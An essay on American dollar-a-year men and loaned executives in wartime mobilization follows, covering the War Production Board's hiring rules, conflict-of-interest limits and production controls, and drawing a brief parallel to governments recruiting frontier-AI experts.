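# Dollar-a-year men and loaned executives as a precedent for building government AI capacity quickly

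## What were dollar-a-year men, and why did governments use them?

A dollar-a-year man was an executive who served the government for a token salary of one dollar a year, usually while a private employer kept paying his regular salary. The United States relied on such men to organize industry in both world wars and the Korean War. The first large wave came in 1917. Merchants, manufacturers, bankers and professional men took posts in departments whose business they knew, for a dollar a year plus necessary expenses, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dollar-a-Year Man*. The federal government employed about 1,000 of them during World War I.

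Two other terms overlap with "dollar-a-year man". WOC, short for "without compensation", is the US category for people who serve the government with no federal salary. A loaned executive is anyone whose employer lends them to a government and expects them back, whoever pays them in the meantime. A car company's vice-president on full company pay could be both a dollar-a-year man and a loaned executive. Bernard Baruch, the Wall Street financier who ran American industrial mobilization in 1918, lived on his own fortune and had no employer to return to. Most of the worry about dollar-a-year men was about their company pay and the jobs they would go back to, so little of it applied to Baruch.

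### Why a dollar changed hands

The usual explanation for the dollar salary, which is about half right, is that American law forbids the government to accept free labor, so an executive who wanted no pay had to take a dollar to count as an employee.

Congress first banned "voluntary service" to the government in 1884, with an exception for sudden emergencies that threaten life or property. It did not want officials to put the government under an obligation to volunteers who might later ask for payment. In 1959, for example, former members of the Ground Observer Corps, a disbanded civilian plane-spotting service, were typing form letters and running the duplicating machine at an Air Force reserve center in Miami. Although they had signed away any claim against the government, the Air Force turned them away after about a month. Congress's audit office, the GAO, agreed with the Air Force in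 *B-139261* (1959), because the clerical jobs would normally carry a salary fixed under federal law, and nobody can waive such a salary unless another statute allows it.

The same opinion explains why the ban did not stop executives from serving. In 1913 the Attorney General had concluded that it did not cover people formally appointed to an office that the law allowed to be unpaid. GAO wrote that such an appointee could work for nothing if he agreed in writing beforehand to give up any claim to pay. GAO still distinguishes "voluntary" services, which agencies must refuse, from "gratuitous" ones, which they may accept with a written record.

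So the ban required an appointment and a written document. It did not require a dollar, since the WOCs served without one. The dollar was a convenience that put the man on the payroll at an agreed wage he could not dispute later. An agency cannot skip these formalities just because there is a crisis. The U.S. Code (2012) excludes from the emergency exception any regular government function whose suspension would not imminently threaten life or property.

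A law of March 3, 1917 was more awkward for the wartime executives, because Congress wrote it to end dollar-a-year salaries. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the federal Bureau of Education had been paying some employees one dollar a year while the Rockefeller Foundation, universities and other private organizations paid their real salaries. Senator Chamberlain of Oregon considered these organizations "inimical to the education of the youth of this country" and proposed to stop the Bureau from receiving their money. Congress passed a much broader law, which barred every government official and employee from receiving a salary "in connection with his services" from any source except the United States or a state, county or municipality. It also barred any person or corporation from adding to a federal salary.

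A month later the country was at war, and companies were soon doing for the war agencies what Rockefeller had done for the Bureau of Education. The U.S. Supreme Court did not explain how wartime officials reconciled this practice with the rule. The wording left some room for dispute, since a company could argue that it was paying a man for his continuing tie to the firm and not for his work in Washington. Critics complained about the vagueness of "in connection with" until 1962, when Congress rewrote the rule and added a general exemption for unpaid officials to the criminal code.

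In 1960 a New York City Bar committee gave three reasons to object to outside parties paying government officials, and the Court adopted them. The outside payer can cut off the official's income, the official may favor the payer even without being pressured, and colleagues and the public will suspect wrongdoing.

But leaving a company outright for a government job can cost an executive a lot of money, as *Crandon* also shows. Five Boeing executives left for government posts in 1981 and 1982. One of them, who became an assistant secretary of the Navy, estimated his loss from the move at about $825,000. Boeing gave him $183,000 when he left, and the Court held such payments lawful because the company had made them before the men entered government service. Few people will take a loss like that for a temporary job. If the company keeps paying the executive, he avoids that loss, and the government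 gets his services for almost nothing.

### The First World War

Britain had turned to businessmen two years before the United States did. After a shortage of artillery shells became a political scandal in 1915, David Lloyd George took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions and filled many of its senior posts with businessmen, whom he called men of "push and go". One of them, Eric Geddes, came from the North Eastern Railway. Many of the recruits took no salary from the state.

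In 1917 the United States lacked coordination more than capacity. *Mobilizing Civilian America*, Tobin and Bidwell's 1940 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an Army whose seven supply services bid against one another and against the Navy. Their orders piled up in the factories and rail yards between Boston and Baltimore, on top of what the Allies had already ordered. Nobody in the government was responsible for deciding which orders came first, and few officials knew enough about any one industry to decide well.

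Businessmen had seen this coming. Howard Coffin, vice-president of the Hudson Motor Company, chaired a private committee that began in 1915 to list the factories capable of making munitions. He and a few allies then lobbied for a permanent body, and in 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense. The Council consisted of six Cabinet secretaries. Attached to it was an unpaid Advisory Commission of seven private citizens:

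- Daniel Willard, a railroad president, for transportation
- Coffin, for munitions and manufacturing
- Julius Rosenwald, president of Sears, Roebuck, for supplies
- Baruch, for raw materials
- Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, for labor
- Hollis Godfrey, a college president, for engineering and education
- Franklin Martin, a surgeon, for medicine

The Council could only investigate and recommend. Tobin and Bidwell thought its main early achievement was recruiting people who had run large organizations and had influence with other industrialists. During 1917 it set up three coordinating boards in succession, but each lacked the authority to do its job. On March 4, 1918, President Wilson gave the last of them, the War Industries Board, a strong chairman, Baruch, and the power to set priorities. Baruch later testified that it took nearly twelve months after the declaration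 of war to establish effective controls. The United States was in the war for nineteen months. The executives had been in Washington from the beginning, so the delay came from their lack of authority.

The Board decided which orders a factory should fill first, while the Army, the Navy and the other purchasing departments continued to place the orders themselves. Its priority ratings determined whether a manufacturer got materials and railroad cars promptly or after a long wait. The ratings were backed by the power to commandeer a product or a whole plant, which the Board used mainly as a threat.

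To set priority ratings sensibly, the War Industries Board needed to know who could make what in each industry. It got this information from more than fifty commodity sections, each covering a product or group of products. The sections dealt with hundreds of war service committees, which industrial leaders ran under the supervision of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

Newton Baker, the wartime Secretary of War, recalled how Baruch used this machinery. When Baruch wanted to fix a price or divert a factory to other work, he sent for the leaders of the industry and explained the national need, with experts from their own field beside him. They went home and gave the orders themselves. Baker doubted that a decree from Washington would have worked nearly as well, and he may have been right. But the method depended on agreement between businessmen inside and outside government, and on matters such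 as price the two groups could easily share an interest opposed to the buyer's. It probably helped that Baruch was a market speculator with no close tie to any one industry, which Tobin and Bidwell count among his qualifications.

### From the Advisory Commission to the War Production Board

Between the wars, the Army drew up plans for mobilizing the economy in another war. Tobin and Bidwell saw four options for who would run it: the military, the existing civilian departments, dollar-a-year men, or some mixture. The planners ruled out the military because they did not want a military dictatorship. They also ruled out most of the civilian departments, reasoning that the work would be new and temporary and that the departments existed to serve a peacetime economy. That left dollar-a-year men, alone or in combination with others. The 1939 edition of the plan proposed to staff its central agency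 with "the patriotic business leaders of the Nation".

President Roosevelt used the business leaders but refused to give them control of the whole economy. He built up the defense administration in stages, replacing each agency as its limits became obvious. The Office for Emergency Management, the White House unit that housed most of the defense agencies, described the first three stages in a handbook in late 1941.

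| Agency | Start | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | May 1940 | Plan and advise; in practice also approve military contracts and review tax relief for new defense plants | Act under a single head with clear authority |
| Office of Production Management (OPM) | January 1941 | Set priorities for deliveries; plan and encourage new factories | Sign contracts, or raise the quantities the Army and Navy asked for |
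| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board (SPAB) | August 1941 | Divide scarce materials between military and essential civilian uses | Carry out its own decisions, which it left largely to OPM |
| War Production Board (WPB) | January 1942 | Direct war production, allocate materials, and order conversion, the switch of factories from civilian to war goods | Control prices or manpower; the armed services still signed their own contracts |

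The change from the Advisory Commission to OPM set off a fight over who would be in charge. William Knudsen, the General Motors president who advised on production, proposed a single director of industrial mobilization with power over nearly the whole home front. Industrial and financial groups wanted control of the program, and the War and Navy Departments mostly sided with them. Labor and other groups that had gained influence under the New Deal were determined to stop them. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter of the official history *The United States at War*, traces the bitterness of the fight to a general belief that whoever managed the program would represent "some class, group or interest". Very few leaders had everyone's trust to represent the nation as a whole.

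Roosevelt dealt with the risk of capture by putting Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman in charge together, so that one interest balanced the other at the top. When reporters asked why he did not want one responsible head, he replied, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." The official history concludes that the partnership worked much better than the critics had foreseen.

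There was no such balance at lower levels. OPM began with separate divisions for production, purchases and priorities, so a manufacturer with one problem might have to see three offices. In 1941 it regrouped its work into 28 industry branches, each handling everything to do with a single industry. The WPB kept the industry branches and often staffed them from the industries they covered, under appointment rules that it had to work out as it went. The branches needed people who knew, for example, which mills could roll which grade of steel, and those people had nearly always learned it at a steel company. A borrowed executive could therefore be most useful in these branches, but he also had the most opportunity there to help his friends.

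### Speed, capture and accountability

Whether the bargain was a good one depends on three tests. The simplest to describe is speed, meaning whether borrowed executives got the work done sooner than the people the government could otherwise have found, such as officers, civil servants or recruits on a federal salary. Speed is quite hard to measure, and a fast appointment achieves little if the appointee then waits a year for the authority to act.

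Capture means that public decisions come to serve the industry they govern. It can happen through self-dealing, as when an official steers a contract to his own firm. It can also happen without corruption, because an official who has spent thirty years in steel tends to see the industry's problems as steel companies do. A conflict of interest, which falls short of capture, is a private stake that could sway an official's decision, whether or not it does. Almost every dollar-a-year man who drew a company salary had such a conflict.

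Accountability means the government can find out what its borrowed executives are doing and act on it. The tools for this include disclosure of the executives' holdings, rules on recusal (standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest), outside investigators, and someone with the power to dismiss them.

The tests are hard to meet together. Vetting takes time, and recusal removes experts from the decisions they know most about. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest would have emptied many of the industry branches.

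Governments now face the choice again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need people who understand how these systems work and fail, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Governments may also have to buy from these companies, regulate them or test their models. An official who needs to know within weeks whether a new model is dangerous will find few experts who aren't paid by its developer or a rival.

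## How did the War Production Board recruit and limit its unpaid executives?

Roosevelt gave all the powers of the new War Production Board to Donald Nelson, who had come to Washington from Sears, Roebuck. The rest of the Board only advised him. Nelson feared that starting afresh with new people would lose momentum, so he kept most of the staff of the Office of Production Management (OPM), including its dollar-a-year men. He also inherited OPM's way of hiring them, which it had worked out during 1941, mostly as problems came up.

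### From appointment to departure

The earliest recruiting was informal. In the summer of 1940 Edward Stettinius left a $100,000-a-year job as chairman of United States Steel to take charge of raw materials for the Advisory Commission. According to Time's *Draft on Business*, he was the most active of the new defense officials in recruiting other businessmen to Washington, many of whom worked for $1 a year.

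OPM added some procedure for appointing staff in January 1941. Division heads chose their own staffs and sent lists of names for approval to OPM's governing Council, made up of Knudsen, Hillman and the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Nelson, who then ran purchasing, and Stettinius, who ran priorities, both did this in OPM's first month, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946). The President approved the division heads.

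One of these was John Biggers of the Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company, whom the Council confirmed as director of production on January 21. Two days later Biggers acknowledged the appointment in a letter and pointed out that he was keeping his connection with the company. By modern standards, it was odd to declare this tie in writing only after he had the job. The Council responded on January 31 with a rule for all of OPM's staff. It considered it "necessary and desirable", in the interest of national defense, to let them keep their ties to their firms and draw company pay while they worked for the government. It recorded nothing about the 1917 law against outside salaries.

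Appointing a dollar-a-year man required the President's authority until the fall of 1941, when Roosevelt delegated it to Knudsen and Hillman. Hillman, a union leader, therefore shared the formal power to appoint business executives. On October 30, OPM approved Administrative Order 30, which set standards for these appointments.

By then the Truman Committee, which was investigating the defense program for the Senate under Harry Truman, was pressing OPM for information about the men it already had. On November 25 the Council discussed sending Truman a public letter that would offer him the facts and promise to dismiss anyone shown to have misused his authority or favored his own firm. It decided instead to supply the requested information in the ordinary way. Even the abandoned promise would have left most of the men fairly safe, because someone would first have had to prove favoritism.

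The executives left in different ways. Stettinius moved on to run Lend-Lease, the program of military aid to the Allies. Knudsen lost his post when Roosevelt abolished OPM, and went to the War Department as a lieutenant general. Robert Guthrie, a businessman in the WPB, resigned in March 1942 over the slow pace of conversion to war production. The WPB lasted until November 1945, when executives who had stayed could return to their companies.

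These men were a small part of the WPB, which grew to about 20,000 people, most of them on federal salaries. In August 1942 its field offices had 4,000 employees, who explained the regulations to manufacturers and helped them with their forms. But until early 1943 the field offices had no power to set priorities and virtually every decision came from Washington, so the executives at headquarters had far more influence than their share of the staff would suggest.

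### What an industry branch decided

The branches covered industries ranging from very small to huge. According to the Civilian Production Administration, the Council created branches in September 1941 for nickel, mica and graphite, plumbing and heating, and printing and publishing.

Much of a branch's work was processing applications from manufacturers. A company that needed steel, valves, wire or paint brushes had to explain what it would use them for. The branch and the priorities staff looked up the company's product on an approved list and gave the application a high rating, a low rating or none. A low rating could mean a long wait, as it had in 1918. In June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications arrived in a single week.

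Nelson let the Army and Navy Munitions Board rate the two services' own orders. The branches handled nearly everything else, including many secondary ratings for military goods.

The WPB's materials branches allocated steel, copper, aluminum and other scarce materials and made users economize. The WPB issued about 400 orders banning a scarce material from particular products, such as chrome from car trim and baby carriages. Another 350 or so restricted whole products, or stopped factories from making them except for the military. Most of these orders date from 1942.

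Work like this needed people who knew the trade. In late 1941, for example, the country was badly short of steel plate, and somebody had to know which strip steel mills could switch to making it. In November, Knudsen reported a schedule for converting enough of these mills to add 1,368,000 tons of annual plate capacity by the end of 1942.

Machine tools raised a similar problem. That same month the Council decided that OPM would not approve any contract calling for machine tools until its Tools Branch had examined the contract and confirmed that the factory needed them. The branch therefore needed people who could look at a part and tell how a factory would make it.

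Uninformed officials could make serious mistakes. In 1942 some locomotive plants switched to making tanks because the officials in charge of tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more.

The branches gained power as the war went on. Nelson announced a reorganization on July 8, 1942, when the work of curtailing civilian goods and expanding factories was "about over", as the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942) put it. He made each branch the main center of control for its industry, subject to policy from above.

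### The limits on a branch

Nelson set out the two best-known limits on January 28, 1942, less than two weeks after the WPB began. The Truman Committee had just published a report criticizing dollar-a-year men. Nelson told the Committee that he could not possibly organize war production without these men, who, Time reported, were still drawing their pay from industry. But he also said that no man from industry would make a decision involving his own company, and that nobody would head a branch if he came directly from the industry it covered.

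The recusal rule caused the WPB little difficulty, since somebody else in the branch could handle the papers of an executive's own company. The rule on branch heads caused far more. A steel man could not run the steel branch, so many branches had a chief who knew little or nothing about the industry or the important people in it. Some of these chiefs were in charge only in name, presumably because subordinates from the trade made the real decisions. If so, the rule partly defeated its own purpose, because the branch still depended on industry men, and the outsider who was supposed to watch them could not easily tell good advice from self-interested advice.

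The branches also worked within totals they did not set. Each quarter, the WPB's Requirements Committee added up the demands for every scarce material, cut them to fit the supply, and divided the supply among the claimants. The Committee consisted of representatives of the main claimants, who each fought for a larger share, and Nelson's representative, who made the final decision. A copper branch could favor one manufacturer over another, but on paper it could not increase the total. In practice, this limit was weak in the first half of 1942 because the people who issued priority ratings did not keep within the Committee's totals, and the ratings had no expiry date.

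No branch had its own lawyers. John Lord O'Brian, the general counsel at OPM and then at the WPB, had insisted from the start that only he could appoint lawyers and that they all work in his department, so an executive could not bring his company's attorney to Washington to draft the orders for his industry.

Businesses could also appeal WPB orders that they said had caused them obvious hardship. The Appeals Division, under Arthur Holcombe, heard these cases and took testimony from businessmen, labor leaders and the WPB's own technicians. Nelson made it a policy never to overrule the division, even when its decision amounted to rewriting a rule. A small firm that suspected a branch of favoring its larger rivals could therefore appeal, but it had to argue hardship rather than bias.

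Nelson kept organized industry at more of a distance than Baruch had in 1918. During the war, the WPB set up more than 750 industry advisory committees, which could only advise. Members paid their own expenses and received no confidential information. The WPB chose them to represent firms of every size and excluded the paid staff of trade associations. These rules were partly meant to guard against antitrust suits, since the members were competitors meeting to discuss their business. Other agencies were less careful. The Petroleum Administration for War relied on the organized oil industry to run its own sector, and the Office of Defense Transportation did much the same with the railroads.

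Finally, Nelson brought people into the WPB who would argue with the industry men. He told the Truman Committee that he had deliberately included "all shades of opinion", from conservative businessmen to professors and career public servants. The Office of Civilian Supply, under Leon Henderson, pushed hardest for fast conversion and became the most effective critic of special interests inside the WPB. In July 1942 Nelson also arranged for labor advisers to work in the more important industry divisions. This worked less well because most of the staff did not want to work with them.

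### Why the contracts stayed with the Army and Navy

Nelson's most important limit kept the whole WPB from taking over military purchasing. Roosevelt's order gave him the power to take it over, and many people urged him to create a civilian buying organization, but he told the Truman Committee that he had not considered the idea for five minutes. He said the kind of men he wanted could not have come to Washington and held the contracting power "without having subjected themselves to great criticism".

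Nelson's argument was that suspicion alone would make good people harder to recruit, and he was probably right. He did not claim that executives would cheat or that Army officers were better buyers. An executive who rates thousands of applications for steel will annoy a lot of companies, but it is hard to trace anyone's profit to him. It is much easier if he signs a $5 million contract with one of his old firm's customers.

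He also had a practical reason. War production had already reached $2.2 billion a month by January 1942, and he believed that moving the purchasing to a new agency would slow production.

Nelson had also worked under a halfway arrangement when he ran purchasing at OPM. The Army and Navy recommended the supplier, quantity and price, then sent their major contracts to his division for clearance. In December 1941 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, estimated that clearing a contract in Washington took 30 days. Much of that time was spent in the Army's own offices, and Patterson thought OPM's final clearance was already largely a formality.

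OPM's recommendations could draw complaints even about contracts it did not award. It sometimes asked the services to give work to industries that had lost materials to the defense program. In October 1941 Patterson told the Council that, because of such a request, the Iron Fireman Manufacturing Company had lost an ordnance award to washing-machine companies that charged more. A week later he corrected himself, saying that Iron Fireman's bid had been the higher one.

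At the WPB, Nelson gave up the clearance too and handed the review of contracts to the Army and Navy Munitions Board. A WPB executive could then influence whether a factory got its steel, but the services decided who got the contracts. Anyone who wanted to favor a firm in both decisions would have needed help from both the WPB and the services.

The separation was not complete. Nelson encouraged his ablest purchasing men to transfer to the Army's and Navy's buying offices, where most of them stayed. Businessmen in those offices did some of the most effective work on simplifying military specifications so that factories could produce faster. When the Truman Committee argued that businessmen rather than career officers should control procurement, Nelson answered that his transfers had already achieved this. The transfers did not in themselves address the men's ties to industry.

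### The paid route

The WPB could also hire people on ordinary federal salaries, which the government had made easier. The Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, had been loosening its procedures since the middle of 1940. On March 15, 1942, it issued regulations that made all new appointments "war service" appointments, under rules designed for speed. The Commission's regional offices recruited candidates directly when they had to, rated applications and carried out the necessary investigations, according to the official description *United States Civil Service Commission*.

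The court's findings in *Levy v. United States* give the dates for one such hire. In October 1943 the WPB asked the Civil Service Commission for permission to hire Levy, a former Interstate Commerce Commission economist, as a labor economist. The Civil Service Commission authorized the appointment on November 9, and the WPB notified him on November 15. The process took between two and six and a half weeks. Levy was probably an easy case, since he already had civil service status from his earlier job.

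One hire is thin evidence, but it suggests that money was a bigger reason than speed to prefer unpaid executives, at least by late 1943. In 1940 Roosevelt's administrative assistants earned $10,000 a year, a tenth of what Stettinius had made at United States Steel. Some people accepted the cut, including James Forrestal, who left Wall Street that summer to become one of those assistants, as Time reported. For an economist like Levy, a federal salary was a normal salary.

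The paid route had one large advantage. An employee who had left his company and lived on his federal salary had no second paymaster.

### What a man like Biggers could decide

John Biggers ranked above a branch chief, but his work at OPM illustrates where Nelson set his limits. In March 1941, OPM defined the duties of its four main units in the Office for Emergency Management's *Office of Production Management Duties and Functions* (1941). Biggers's unit was the Division of Production, and the others dealt with priorities, purchases and research.

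Much of the work raised no difficulty. The Division of Production collected information on idle factories and tools, and it helped smaller firms get defense work as subcontractors. Biggers also gave advice on the Army's airplane contracts, which adjusted the price when wages rose, as measured by an index of aircraft industry wages. In February 1941 Biggers, who chaired the Advisory Commission's tax and finance committee, proposed using a broader index of wages in durable goods manufacturing. This would protect the Army from paying for all of the increase if aircraft wages rose faster than other wages. The Council approved his letter and sent it to Patterson, because the contracts belonged to the Army. As a glass executive, Biggers had no obvious stake in the matter, and others could reject his advice.

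Under the rules Nelson announced a year later, a man with Biggers's ties to Libbey-Owens-Ford could have continued to do all of this, and could also have headed a steel or lumber branch. The rules would have barred him from heading a glass branch or ruling on the company's applications. He also could not have awarded military contracts, because the WPB left those to the armed services.

The difficult cases were decisions about a whole industry. On January 21, 1941, at the meeting that confirmed Biggers, the Council agreed not to recommend a general cut in car production for the first half of the year. Biggers was not a member of the Council and did not make this decision, but his company, Libbey-Owens-Ford, sold glass to carmakers, and cars need a lot of glass. Nelson's rule would have stopped a man in Biggers's position from deciding how much material his own company received. It is much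 less clear that the rule would have stopped him from helping to decide how many cars Detroit could build, though that decision might have been worth far more to the company.

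## Did borrowed executives speed up American war production?

American factories produced war goods slowly in 1940 and 1941 and very quickly in 1942 and 1943. Businessmen held many important jobs in Washington in both periods, so their presence cannot by itself explain why production sped up. At about the same time, the country also entered the war, Congress voted almost unlimited money, and the government paid for new factories on a huge scale.

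### The production record

When Knudsen became the government's production adviser in May 1940, the United States had almost no arms industry. The country made 309 tanks that year. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman 1996), a National Defense University study, reports that Chrysler, the first big tank manufacturer, did not receive blueprints and an order until nine months after Germany invaded Poland. War production rose from 2 percent of national output in 1939 to only 10 percent in 1941, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt). At the time of Pearl Harbor, about 15 percent of industrial production was for war, according to *Defensive War*, part of the official history.

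Output then rose very fast. The $2.2 billion of January 1942 equals about $26 billion a year. *Full Tide of War*, the next part of the same history, puts direct military production at more than $62 billion a year by late 1943. Total munitions output peaked that November, although aircraft production kept growing in 1944, when the United States made roughly 60 percent of the Allies' combat munitions. Gropman reprints the WPB's own counts, which indicate the scale.

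| Product | July 1940 to December 1941 (18 months) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 23,240 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
| Tanks | 4,203 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 |
| Maritime Commission ships | 136 | 760 | 1,949 | 1,786 |
| Military trucks | 208,034 | 647,342 | 648,404 | 620,532 |

The slow start is less damning for Knudsen than it looks, because factories had to be built before they could produce anything. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and a peak of almost $8.5 billion in 1942. *Defensive War* says Knudsen made "a great contribution" to this expansion despite the weak organization he had to work with. His staff also did useful groundwork. Merrill Meigs, for example, surveyed the aircraft industry's capacity for OPM and looked for ways to standardize planes for mass production.

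Carmakers, however, kept making cars until February 10, 1942. Some of OPM's businessmen resisted converting plants to war production, and many companies feared that after the war they would have more factories than they needed, as they had in the Depression.

After 1941 the United States could not make more of everything. Losman and colleagues report that steel output rose by only 18 percent between 1941 and 1943, while shipbuilding grew almost fivefold and the output of explosives and ammunition about ninefold. Much of the steel had to come from other users, so officials in Washington had to decide which users would go without.

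### How the priority ratings lost their meaning

As in 1918, the government started by giving orders priority ratings, with higher-rated orders filled first. It rated certain military orders from the summer of 1940, and in March 1941 OPM turned the ratings into a general system with the letters A, B and C, each split into ten grades.

Soon too many orders had an A-1 rating, so OPM split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. When too many orders had high grades again, officials added an AA band at the top, and later AAA. Each new grade helped only until enough buyers had obtained it.

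The ratings were also "extensible", meaning a contractor with an A-rated order could apply the rating to any material he decided he needed for the job. After Pearl Harbor, nothing limited the number of orders either. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and the purchasing offices placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the American economy had produced in its best previous year.

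Once a manufacturer had more top-rated orders than he could fill, he could no longer use the ratings to decide what to make first and had to go by the date of the order. The Navy could then get electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year, while an urgent Army order waited. *Defensive War* describes a priority at this point as nothing more than a "hunting license". During the summer of 1942, scores of production lines shut down because different programs were competing for the same components.

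Businessmen and officers were both responsible for the rating system's failure. OPM's business staff had built the system. An investment banker, Ferdinand Eberstadt, chaired the Army and Navy Munitions Board, which rated the military orders, but in practice the board was controlled by the office of General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization. Another businessman, J. S. Knowlson, supervised the ratings that the WPB issued itself. Knowing the steel trade would not have saved the system, because nobody had tied the number of ratings to the tons of steel available.

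### The Controlled Materials Plan

The WPB's first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, did tie them together. The WPB made it compulsory for the metals industries in June 1942. Each factory reported what it was making, what metal it had in stock and what it needed. The WPB then cut these requests to fit the supply and told each factory how much it could buy. The plan uncovered large excess stocks. But component makers seldom knew where their products would end up, and critics pointed out that a plant might have to close if Washington lost its form. Some large industrialists and the Army's supply organization attacked the plan as unworkable.

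In September 1942 Nelson appointed two new vice chairmen. Eberstadt took charge of materials, and Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, took charge of production. Eberstadt started with three rival proposals:

- The WPB's Steel Committee had just returned from England and wanted to copy the British system of allocating steel.
- A group of automotive engineers wanted to give each main contractor warrants for the materials and parts that its war contracts required.
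- The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each scarce material, which they would distribute to their own contractors.

Eberstadt put these groups behind locked doors, together with British advisers who had flown over for the purpose, and came out with a compromise. Nelson approved it, and the WPB announced it on November 2 as the Controlled Materials Plan. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminum, and it worked as follows each quarter:

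1. Each manufacturer listed the metal it needed to make one unit of its product and passed the list up to the company it supplied.
2. The main contractor added its own needs to those of its subcontractors and sent the total to the agency that had ordered the goods, such as the Army.
3. The agency estimated the needs of all its programs and submitted them to the WPB.
4. The WPB's Requirements Committee cut the requests to fit the supply, as before, but now gave each agency a fixed amount of each metal.
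5. The agency divided its metal among its main contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest of the allotment down to their subcontractors.
6. Each company used its allotment as permission to buy from the mills.

Under the ratings, an officer who ordered too many tanks could take steel from somebody else's ships. The new plan gave the Army a fixed amount to divide, so the steel for extra tanks had to come from the Army's own trucks or guns. Gropman notes that the plan forced everyone who used raw materials to plan ahead.

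The Controlled Materials Plan took many thousands of people to run. The War Production Board (WPB) allocated 23 categories of steel separately, and one shipyard alone needed 763 kinds of steel plate every month. Losman and colleagues judge that the plan solved most of the materials problems by the end of 1943. But it came too late to explain the surge of 1942, and munitions output peaked only four months after it took full effect. Its main achievement was probably to keep production growing in 1943, when the economy had little slack left.

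A shipyard with plenty of steel could still be waiting for valves. Charles Wilson dealt with these components. From February 1943 the WPB made manufacturers of the scarcest parts submit their delivery schedules for approval. It could then freeze a schedule so that no customer could move ahead of another, or move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. Experience running a big manufacturer probably helped more here than anywhere else in the WPB. But one scheme, which traced scarce parts to the ship or tank they were meant for, created so much paperwork that the WPB cut it back in February 1944.

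The two vice chairmen also clashed because both needed the WPB's industry divisions, Eberstadt to distribute metal and Wilson to schedule production. Wilson reportedly complained that the aluminum supplied under Eberstadt came in the wrong sizes and shapes for aircraft parts. According to Time's *Business Struggle for Power*, the fight reached a crisis over a shortage of components for escort ships, aviation fuel and synthetic rubber. Eberstadt's ties to the military made things worse, since the services were reportedly trying to get rid of Nelson. In February 1943, before Eberstadt's plan took effect, Nelson asked him to resign and gave Wilson both jobs.

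### The feasibility dispute

Dividing materials fairly could not help much if the military was asking for more than the country could make. Most of the people who worked out that it was asking for too much were economists.

Nelson had set up a small Planning Committee with no administrative duties. Its head was Robert Nathan, a 33-year-old career government economist. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called him an "all-out expansionist", so he did not want a smaller war effort. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, ran its program analysis section, according to the War Production Board's minutes of the committee.

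In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks and 8 million tons of shipping within the year. The WPB added up the services' programs for 1942 and got about $60 billion, but it estimated that the economy could produce about $40 billion.

Kuznets and Nathan based their challenge on the size of the national product and the labor force, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001). Both limited how much could go to the war, however urgent each program was. HistoryNet describes the disagreement as one between people who thought about outputs, such as tanks and landing craft, and people who thought about inputs, such as steel and copper. The officers had estimated inputs poorly. Before the war, the Army and Navy Munitions Board had estimated that a four-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, but the real figure was nearly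 a million tons.

The committee first reported in March 1942. Nelson took the problem to Roosevelt and insisted that the services revise their programs. The Army cut its supply program for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $38 billion at the end of May, but by September it had risen to $40 billion. Meanwhile, the combined programs for 1943 had reached $115 billion, which the WPB thought was about $45 billion too much.

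The economists argued that setting production goals too high reduced the number of usable weapons, because factories ran ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones needed to go with them. The easy items also used up scarce materials. In some shipyards, inspectors found steel that the builders could not use for 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. Some supply officers were trying to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years.

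Somervell was furious. In October he wrote a memorandum urging the WPB to reject and suppress the findings, according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a Hoover Institution review of a book on the dispute. Nathan presented the report to the Board on October 6, and several generals, admirals and under secretaries defended their programs at the meetings that followed. The economists won when Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the total. By November 12 the Army had cut its 1942 program to $31 billion, close to what it got.

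The economists had been somewhat too pessimistic, since production in 1942 was about 10 percent above their theoretical maximum, but the services' programs had called for production about 50 percent above it. Nelson, a businessman, deserves credit for taking the economists' side against the Army, but the calculation did not depend on anyone's experience in industry.

### Whom the historians credit

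Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) makes the best-known case for crediting business with American war production. Andrews writes in *Review of Arthur Herman's "Freedom's Forge"* that Herman believes American business won the war but lost "the narrative". The book rejects the view that a competent federal government guided rearmament, according to the Kirkus review, also titled *Freedom's Forge*. Rein, in a critical review also titled *Freedom's Forge*, objects that the book plays down the collaboration of government, business and labor.

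Even if Herman is right about business, his argument does not settle whether the government should have borrowed executives. His book tells the story through two industrialists, Knudsen and Henry Kaiser, as Noahpinion's *Book Review* explains. Kaiser's shipbuilding is good evidence that businessmen could produce quickly, but he did it as a contractor outside the government.

The historian Mark Wilson (no relation to the WPB's vice chairman) gives the government much more credit in *Destructive Creation* (2016). The book describes business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter" partners (quoted in Duncan's 2017 review, *Destructive Creation*). Companies resented wartime regulation and ran an aggressive publicity campaign that praised their own work and dismissed the government's, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World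 War II* (2017). If so, some of the credit that business later received came from its own publicity.

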